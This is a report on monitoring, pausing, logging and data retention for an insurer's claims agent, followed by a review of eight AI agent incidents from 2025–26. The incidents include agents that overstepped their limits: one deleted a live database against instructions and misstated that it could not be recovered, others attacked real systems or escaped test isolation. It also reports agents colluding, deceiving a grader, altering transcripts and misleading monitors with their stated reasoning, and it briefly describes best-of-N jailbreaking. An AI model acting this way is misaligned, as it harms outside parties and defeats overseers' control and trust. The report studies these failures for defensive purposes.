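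Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection of loss of control has lagged behind AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain what they can't see. The cap partly addresses this by limiting the money lost even if no monitor detects the problem, but it does nothing about leaked medical records.

A pause can cover one claim, one tool or the whole agent. If each of the 404 daily alerts stopped the whole agent, the agent would stop about every three and a half minutes. If each alert held only its own claim until the second model had read it, about 4% of claims would wait a few minutes and customers would hardly notice. The insurer should stop the whole agent automatically only for events that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as a payment on the bank's list that never passed through the enforcement point.

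The pause has to happen at the enforcement point. Telling the model to stop isn't enough, because the model may be following somebody else's instructions. The payment service must also hold any payments the agent has already requested. Otherwise some will go out after the pause, or all will go out together when the agent restarts.

The analyst should first block the agent's certificate at the token service, because the certificate lasts an hour and lets the agent get new payment tokens for claim after claim. If the agent paid the limit on every claim, and no other delay or cap stopped it, the insurer would lose 208,000 euros in that hour. A payment token covers one claim and lasts two minutes, so leaving one active risks at most 480 or 500 euros. After blocking the certificate, the analyst should cancel the tokens already issued and close any open connections. The insurer then replaces every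 other secret that was in the agent's memory.

Shutting down the machine erases the agent's memory, and the operator can't copy that memory from a confidential virtual machine, so the agent's program needs a function that writes out an encrypted copy before shutdown. The program should encrypt the copy with a separate key that investigators can use. If it used the agent's usual key, the analyst would lock the investigators out when she revoked access to that key. She should also suspend the automatic deletion of logs for every claim involved.

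Before the restart, an engineer sends copies of the forty false claims through the repaired system. She also clears the agent's stored notes, in case they still contain text from the letters that could mislead it again. The response plan from Open Security Architecture calls for a phased return with closer monitoring. The insurer might start with 100 small claims, have people check all of them, and move up to 1,000 the next day.

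### Testing with harmless events

The best way to check whether monitoring works is to plant cases that it should catch. For example, a test team at an insurer invents customers whose bank accounts belong to the insurer, then submits false claims in their names at random times. The analysts know that such tests happen but not which claims are tests. The team keeps a sealed list of the test claims so that nobody later mistakes one for real fraud.

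As with the log drill, 20 tests are too few. A monitor that catches 19 of them could have a true detection rate from about 75% to nearly 100%, while catching 285 out of 300 narrows the range to roughly 92 to 97%. Running two tests a day produces 300 in five months. The insurer should count separately how many tests raise an alert and how many the analysts act on. If the monitor flags 95% and the analysts dismiss a fifth of those, the insurer stops only 76%.

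Planted events measure how well the monitors find the kinds of harm the test team has imagined. The insurer can also check whether a monitor had flagged each fraud that it learns about in another way, such as from a customer's complaint or a call from the bank. It will collect fewer of these cases, but because the test team didn't choose them, they can include kinds of harm the team hadn't imagined. OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports works on the same principle.

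A broken monitor can go unnoticed because a lack of alerts may look like a lack of problems. The insurer can send an obvious test event every hour and notify an engineer if the event doesn't trigger an alert within five minutes. It should also compare the number of steps the monitors scored with the number logged. A gap of 0.1%, about the most that OpenAI reports, would leave 400 of the insurer's steps unexamined every day.

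To measure the time to pause, the test team runs the same planted event during office hours and in the middle of the night, and times each part. The results might look like this.

| Part of the response | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Sunday, 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The record reaches the monitor | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| The monitor scores it | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| An analyst opens the alert | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
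| She decides to pause | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| The last payment stops | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total | 10 minutes 35 seconds | 31 minutes 35 seconds |

At 3,500 euros a minute, the slower response on Sunday would cost about 73,000 euros more. A faster monitor could cut the delay by at most 20 seconds, while paying someone to be awake, or letting software hold payments until an analyst arrives, could cut it by more than 20 minutes.

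To measure the time to revoke, an engineer orders the revocation of a test agent's credentials, then tries them every ten seconds at the token service, the payment service, the mail server and the policy database, including over connections that were already open. The measurement runs from the order until the last service or connection rejects the credentials. An investigator then tries to open the saved memory without the engineers' help, and the test team restarts the agent to check that no held payment goes out without approval.

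## Keeping monitoring and logs from exposing private data

An agent's log can expose data to people whom the access rules would otherwise block. Tom can't open Ines's injury claim in the claims system, but if he can search the log, he can read the claim's medical report there. Six months of the insurer's log contain data from about 1.8 million claims, including letters, draft replies and any passwords that customers pasted into emails.

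This problem is harder for AI providers because they also look for misuse by their own customers. Keeping prompts in readable form can help a provider notice that somebody is using its model to plan a break-in, but it also lets thieves and courts get readable copies.

The insurer runs its agent's model itself, so no provider holds the letters. If it sent the traces behind its 404 daily alerts to a provider's stronger model for review, and the provider kept them for 30 days, the provider would hold about 12,000 full claim histories at any time, or nearly 4 GB of text.

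### Four ways to look for misuse

A provider that keeps readable logs for a fixed time can compare requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gives the example of an attacker who might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either conversation alone could come from an ordinary engineer. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a forbidden request, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as a reason to keep prompts and analyse them together.

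With zero data retention, the provider checks each request as it arrives and discards the text after replying. It can still refuse an explicit request for malware, but it has no earlier requests to compare a new one with.

The provider could instead run the monitor in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep the machine's operator out. The history stays encrypted, and a key service releases the keys only to approved monitoring software that outputs nothing but a flag. A flag with 16 possible categories and four levels of severity carries six bits, so even a rigged monitor would need more than 10,000 flags to leak one 8-kilobyte letter. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the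 difficulties. An appeal is hard to review, for example, if nobody at the provider can read the conversation that led to a ban.

Software on the user's device could also check a prompt before encrypting it. But the user controls the device, so an attacker can disable the check or test prompts against a copy of it until one passes. The check also misses a campaign that several people run from different devices. The model still has to read the prompt, so keeping the text from the provider's own staff also requires protected hardware.

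| Arrangement | What the provider sees | Misuse it can catch | What a court or thief could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable logs for a fixed time | Any text its rules let staff open | Patterns across requests and accounts | All the text still in the logs |
| No retention | Nothing after the reply | Misuse visible in a single request | No past text |
| Monitor in protected hardware | A category and a severity | Patterns across the encrypted history | Flags and ciphertext, or the text if they also get the keys |
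| Check on the user's device | A flag, or nothing | Known patterns, if the user leaves the check on | Flags, and whatever is on a seized device |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Anthropic requires conversations with its most capable models to be retained. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

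OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its frontier models, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Business customers need prior approval. Under OpenAI's developer terms, approved customers can instead choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, a less strict option that keeps their content out of the abuse logs, except for some images and files.

| Service | Normal retention | Exceptions |
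|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; eligible businesses can temporarily use Fable without retention |
| Anthropic's other models, with a zero-retention agreement | None | Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them; some cached data stays for up to 24 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 30 days | Longer if the law requires it |
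| OpenAI's API with zero retention | None | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |

The insurer should first read the exceptions to a "zero retention" agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, such an agreement doesn't cover a medical report that the insurer uploads through Anthropic's file service.

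OpenAI and Anthropic are also building systems that check a customer's history without showing it to the provider's staff. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the history stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the history can stay in the customer's cloud account, and alerts go to the customer.

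In either system, software that the provider wrote still has to decrypt the text to check it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is therefore a weaker claim than "our systems can't see it". Neither company had explained how its software would do this or published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention protected hardware, so customers can't assume they will be able to verify what the software sends out.

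### Should the provider be able to look?

The first argument for provider monitoring is that it can protect people outside the conversation, such as victims of cyberattacks, who never agreed that the attacker's prompts should stay private. Anthropic reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated attacks, sometimes with credentials stolen from business customers. A customer may not notice that a thief is using its key, but the provider can compare traffic across accounts. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can also tell a hired security tester from an attacker, which is hard to do from only a category and a severity rating. Anthropic expected the 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors didn't follow, which is some evidence that it thinks the rule is necessary.

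One argument for strong privacy is that, to catch a few attackers, an AI provider would store the secrets of people nobody suspects, such as a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients, who never dealt with the provider. The provider also decides what counts as unsafe. Neither company has disclosed its criteria, so customers can't predict which conversations a reviewer will open, and Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years. Some customers have refused these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. If a customer switches to a model on its own machines, no provider can monitor how it uses that model.

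Anthropic and OpenAI both accept automated checks across requests, but they mainly disagree about who keeps the evidence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. In August he said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position with its newer system.

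Sending alerts to the customer suits a bank whose key has been stolen, although the bank has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, who would then be reviewing alerts about himself. OpenAI's design handles that case better because the company can act on a severe alert without the customer's help. Anthropic still checks each request in real time, but those checks miss attacks spread over many requests.

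The insurer can avoid the choice by reviewing its 404 traces with a second open-weight model on its own machines. If that model misses too much, the insurer should replace the names and medical details in the traces before sending any to a provider.

### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

A court can override a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their models. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and the ordinary API. It didn't affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to keep. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but in October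 it was still storing some data from April to September 2025.

The publishers also asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). On 7 November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million that it had randomly sampled from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that might contain text from the New York Times.

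Wang refused, partly because the other chats could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that it used the articles lawfully. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards for users: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use the evidence. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026), and OpenAI complied.

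In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output from before the company added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). As of 2 November the court had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

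Removing identifying details can still leave some users identifiable. If the process missed a name in one chat out of 1,000, the publishers' lawyers could identify people in 20,000 of the 20 million chats. But heavier redaction can make the chats useless as evidence. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports the publishers' allegations that OpenAI removed so much from the sample that nobody could use it, and that it had already gathered about 78 million anonymised chats for its own searches before they sued.

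In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data in the first place. The preservation order supports his point, since it didn't affect zero-retention customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court order in a lawsuit against the provider could cover customer-held logs.

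### Open databases and outside readers

A careless setting can expose logs. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database accessible from the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

Authorised access to conversations can also raise privacy concerns. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI lets staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but any company that sends transcripts to contractors should expect customers to ask who reads them.

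### Five steps for the insurer's log

1. **Remove secrets before writing.** The agent's program has a list of its own tokens, so it can search each record for them and write a token's number instead. Customers' passwords are harder to find. Pattern searches catch some of them, and a small model can look for others. In April 2026 OpenAI released an open-weight model, Privacy Filter, that masks personal information in text. No filter is perfect. If one step in 1,000 contained a password and the filter missed 1% of those, four a day would still reach the log.
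2. **Encrypt sensitive fields separately.** An investigator needs the account number from a forged letter, so the insurer shouldn't mask everything. It can encrypt prompts, letters and replies with a separate data key for each claim, and leave times, tool names and rule decisions readable to the monitors. Fixed rules and statistical tests then rarely need a key. The model that reads transcripts does, and gets one as an approved service.
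3. **Require a reason.** To open a transcript, an analyst enters the alert number and gets that claim's key for an hour. If there is no alert, a second person has to approve. She reviews only about 23 cases a day, so this costs her little time.
4. **Log the readers.** The key service records who opened which claim, when and why. Each week, someone outside the monitoring team compares the record with the alerts. The analyst should have opened about 160 transcripts, and 400 would need an explanation.
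5. **Set deletion dates.** The insurer could keep the text for six months, the legal minimum for high-risk systems, and the structured fields for several years. The dates have to cover backups and the copies attached to alerts. A lawsuit or an incident should suspend deletion only for the claims it involves, and someone should check every month whether each suspension is still necessary.

An engineer can test the first two steps with a letter that contains an invented password and an unusual phrase. She then searches the log, the alerts and last night's backup. The password shouldn't appear in any of them, and the phrase should appear only after she requests the claim's key.

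### Erasing one record without breaking the chain

Deletion dates conflict with the hash chain that protects the log. If the insurer deletes the prompt from claim 4417's record, the record no longer matches its hash, and an auditor can't tell whether the insurer erased the prompt properly or someone tampered with the record. The insurer can avoid this by encrypting the prompt, putting a hash of the encrypted version in the chain, and destroying the key on the deletion date instead of deleting the prompt.

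The toy chain from the previous example shows why this works. Each new hash is the previous hash multiplied by 7, plus the record's value, keeping only the last three digits. Suppose the private value is 480 and the key is 731. Their sum is 1211, so the ciphertext is 211. If the previous hash is 710, the new hash is 181, the last three digits of 710 × 7 + 211. After the insurer destroys the key, an auditor can still compute 181 from 710 and 211 but can't recover the private value, because 211 could stand for any value from 0 to 999.

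For claim 4417, AES-256 replaces the addition and SHA-256 replaces the multiplication. Using one key per claim produces 1.8 million keys in six months, which take up less than 60 MB before wrapping. The wrapped keys need a separate table that allows deletion, because the insurer can't remove anything from the append-only log. On the deletion date, two people approve the erasure, and the insurer deletes the wrapped key and all its backups. The key service then adds a record of the destruction to the chain.

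Hashing the readable text instead would be a mistake, especially for short fields. A twelve-digit policy number has a trillion possible values, and a graphics card that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all in about 17 minutes. Even the hash of a whole letter lets anyone who has a copy of the letter confirm that the agent read it. The insurer should therefore replace the document hashes in its payment records with hashes of the encrypted documents.

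Destroying the key doesn't make other copies of the letter unreadable. The letter may still be in the claims system, an analyst's notes or the agent's saved memory, and a thief who copied the readable text or the unwrapped key still has that copy. The current model was trained on old claim letters, so it may have memorised some of them.

The readable fields also remain. They show that Ines asked the agent to settle claim 4417 for 480 euros, and a similar record for an injury claim would show that the agent opened a medical report. Someone who knows the customer could guess the rest. The insurer can encrypt more fields, but its monitors then need keys more often.

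Erasure also destroys evidence. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's actions, and a customer may need the text of a letter to do so. A dishonest employee could also destroy a key to hide a fraud. The chain would show when the key was destroyed and who approved it, but nobody could recover the record's contents. The insurer should check for open disputes before destroying a key. It should also ask its data protection authority whether destroying the key counts as erasure, since the ciphertext still exists.

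To test whether destroying a key makes a claim unreadable, an engineer destroys the key for a made-up claim and asks the external auditor to verify the chain, which should still pass. She then restores last month's backup of the key table on an isolated machine with access to the key service and tries to open the claim. If it opens, the backup still contains a usable copy of the key.

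## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about these controls

Eight incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 have enough public detail to compare. For each, we look at what access existed, which control failed or was missing, how anyone noticed, what investigators could establish from the logs, and what changed afterwards.

There were three kinds of failure. In cases of stolen authority, someone uses a credential issued to someone else, and the owner has to revoke it. In cases of excessive authority, an agent uses a permission that its operator granted but its task didn't require, and the operator has to remove it. In cases of broken isolation, an agent reaches a system its operator believed was out of reach. Revoking credentials or removing permissions may not fix this, because nobody meant to grant the access.

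### Permissions the task didn't need

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his approval. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to Lemkin's posts at the time.

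The agent had permission to change the live database, and only a written instruction prohibited changes. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's restore function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically. The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's and Masad's posts, but there is little doubt about the remedy. The insurer's enforcement point would have blocked the deletion, because none of its six rules allows deletions.

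The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents broad access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge it ran 122 times with several models. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. To measure what the models could do, it also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

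On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. No monitor had been watching the agents' actions in real time. After the alert, reviewers searched all 122 runs, with software and by hand, and identified 19 actions in total. The records contained mixed evidence on whether the agents knew their targets were real. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on vigilant people.

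AISI now requires a reason for any internet access. It is also introducing finer network controls for its cyber tests, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the insurer can't apply that rate to its own agent. AISI was asking models without their usual filters to hack, and the 19 actions were closely connected.

### Tokens stolen from a supplier

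Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers used OAuth tokens to connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy customers' data. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

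The theft didn't depend on any flaw in Salesforce, which accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid.

On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which cancelled the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice didn't say anyone had stolen them. Google's warning came six days later, and until then customers who had read only Salesloft's notice had little reason to look for stolen data. The delay mattered because the intruders were collecting more credentials, including Amazon cloud access keys (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*). Wiz reports that they also used Drift tokens to read a few Google Workspace mailboxes.

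The intruders deleted the jobs that had run their searches, but the logs survived, according to TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Customers could therefore still investigate what data had left their accounts. The companies involved revoked the tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's marketplace.

If the intruders had the tokens by the end of June, as McDermott's account implies, their credentials still worked at least 39 days later. The insurer's ten-minute tokens would have expired long before then. But the intruders also took refresh tokens, long-lived credentials used to get new tokens. Binding each credential to a private key might not have stopped them, because they were inside the supplier's platform and could perhaps have taken the keys too.

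Although the insurer can't repair a supplier's security, it can keep a list of the suppliers that hold tokens for its systems, note what each token can read, and practise revoking one. It can also cap the number of records each token may read in a day. If a chatbot normally looks up 300 customers a day, a cap slightly above that would block an export of two million letters.

### Test systems left open by mistake

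In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic believed that the agents had no internet access, and the prompts described a simulation without it, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions.

- In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
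- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

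Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and by the next day had found three of the four cases among 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it could reach hadn't noticed either. However, the public registry's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

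The transcripts let Anthropic reconstruct the agents' actions months later, but they were a poor guide to what the models believed. In July, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning and concluded that they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it thought that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, and that it shouldn't have based such strong claims on what a model said it believed.

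A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on these cases, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A type that reads the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. This supports the insurer's choice to base alerts on actions that other services have recorded.

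The tests lacked a check that the barrier existed. Anthropic says validating every internet path beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since added monitoring, hardened its test systems and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

The insurer can run a small program inside the agent's sandbox that tries to contact an outside address the insurer owns. The program should run before the agent starts and every hour afterwards. If a connection succeeds, the agent should stop until someone has closed the path.

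### A barrier that the agents got through

OpenAI's test agents got past a working barrier. They were solving exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, without the filters that OpenAI puts on released models. They had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and many of them used the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exchanged messages through this service and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

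They found credentials there that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they used the credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to break into parts of its production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date | What people noticed and did |
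|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool reported network scanning; on-call staff traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service; they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
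| 7 July | The cyber tests resumed on a rebuilt service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' saved files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced |

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July reached people who investigated them, so detection worked better than the response. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. Pausing the tests in June would have delayed some results. Like the insurer's analyst, the on-call staff needed authority to pause before the cause was known.

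Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself. A language model that sorts its security alerts linked several signals, and the company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack material, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

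OpenAI has removed the shared service from the test environment, put riskier code behind two separate layers of network isolation, and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had already studied this incident closely when it tested the monitors on it, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next incident.

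Impossible tasks also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and Anthropic's January agent had no way to stop. The insurer's agent should therefore always be able to hand an unsolved claim to a person, and the insurer shouldn't score that as a failure.

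### What the logs could establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

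The records were extensive but incomplete. METR estimates that its roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board in the week of the attack. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained further control of its systems, so METR couldn't rule out that an agent had altered some of them before they were copied.

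The agents wanted to deceive the program that scored their work, and at least 96 transcripts contain tool calls whose recorded command or result differs from what happened. METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind but can't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two findings may concern different logs or attempts, and neither organisation reconciles them. The insurer would need its second record to expose false entries, because a hash chain would accept them.

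The investigators also had too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents made errors that people didn't catch for some time, and METR says it can't rule out that the agents deliberately misled the investigators. Unlike a 40-step claim, which a person can follow, an incident with a thousand agents needs records that ordinary software can check against each other.

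### Comparing the failures

| Control that failed or was missing | Incident | Kind of failure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of live data from development | Replit | Excessive authority | The customer |
| Limits on internet use, live monitoring | AISI | Excessive authority | AISI's network monitoring, after three days |
| Protection of a supplier's tokens | Salesloft Drift | Stolen authority | Salesloft, 12 days after the copying began |
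| A check that the test network was closed | Anthropic, four incidents | Broken isolation | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| A secure boundary around a shared service, response to alerts | OpenAI's test systems | Broken isolation | OpenAI, which at first let the tests continue |
| Protection of user credentials, safe handling of uploaded data | Hugging Face | Stolen authority, then broken isolation | Hugging Face, within days |

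The last two rows describe one incident, which involved all three kinds of failure if the agents' shared credential counts as excessive authority. A response plan that covered only one kind would have left part of the attack running. Replacing the stolen Hugging Face credentials cut off one route but left OpenAI's boundary open, and repairing the boundary would not have revoked credentials that the agents had already copied elsewhere.

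### Would least privilege have prevented most of them?

Least privilege would clearly have saved Lemkin's database. It would probably also have stopped most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI, if the agents could have downloaded tools from approved sites without posting anything. AISI's main account doesn't identify the sites the agents needed, so it is hard to say how narrow the list of approved sites could have been. A narrower list would also have made the test less realistic.

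Anthropic's four incidents are harder to classify. Its policy already allowed the agents no internet access, which is the least possible, but nobody had checked that the network enforced it. Counting these as incidents that least privilege would have prevented makes the claim almost true by definition, because any rule prevents what it forbids if it is enforced.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence against the claim. On 5 and 6 July the company removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again through another flaw. METR adds that the agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. Applying least privilege more strictly would have meant denying them the service altogether, as OpenAI eventually did, but some tasks needed packages. OpenAI concludes that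 least privilege remains vital and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

Narrower tokens would have reduced the loss in the Drift incident but would not have prevented the theft. How much they would have helped depends on what each customer's token could read and what the chatbot needed, and the public accounts don't give enough detail to estimate this.

Least privilege would therefore have prevented two of the eight incidents, or six if Anthropic's four count. Those four share one cause, so least privilege would have addressed two or three of the five distinct causes. Saying it would have prevented "most" incidents requires a generous definition. The evidence still supports making least privilege the insurer's first step, because it is the clearest remedy for excessive authority and limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The insurer also has to test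 its barriers from the inside and give someone the power to stop the agent.

### Incidents that nobody reports

These eight cases are a selected sample. Blocked actions seldom become news, so a list of incidents can't show how often each control succeeds. The list also leaves out failures that weren't detected or disclosed. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and most companies haven't published such a search. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

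Six of the eight incidents come from hacking tests in which an organisation had switched off safeguards. They are good evidence that capable agents will look for gaps in a barrier under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about an agent that pays motor claims. The organisations at fault also wrote most of the accounts. OpenAI chose the dates that METR examined and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the detailed account of which controls failed comes from OpenAI.

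The insurer can search its own traces for unnoticed incidents. Six months of traces contain about 73 million steps. Anthropic first used simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, to narrow 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or about 2%, and then had a model review those. If the insurer narrowed its traces by the same proportion, its model would have about 1.5 million steps to review. Finding nothing would be only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents it now knows about.
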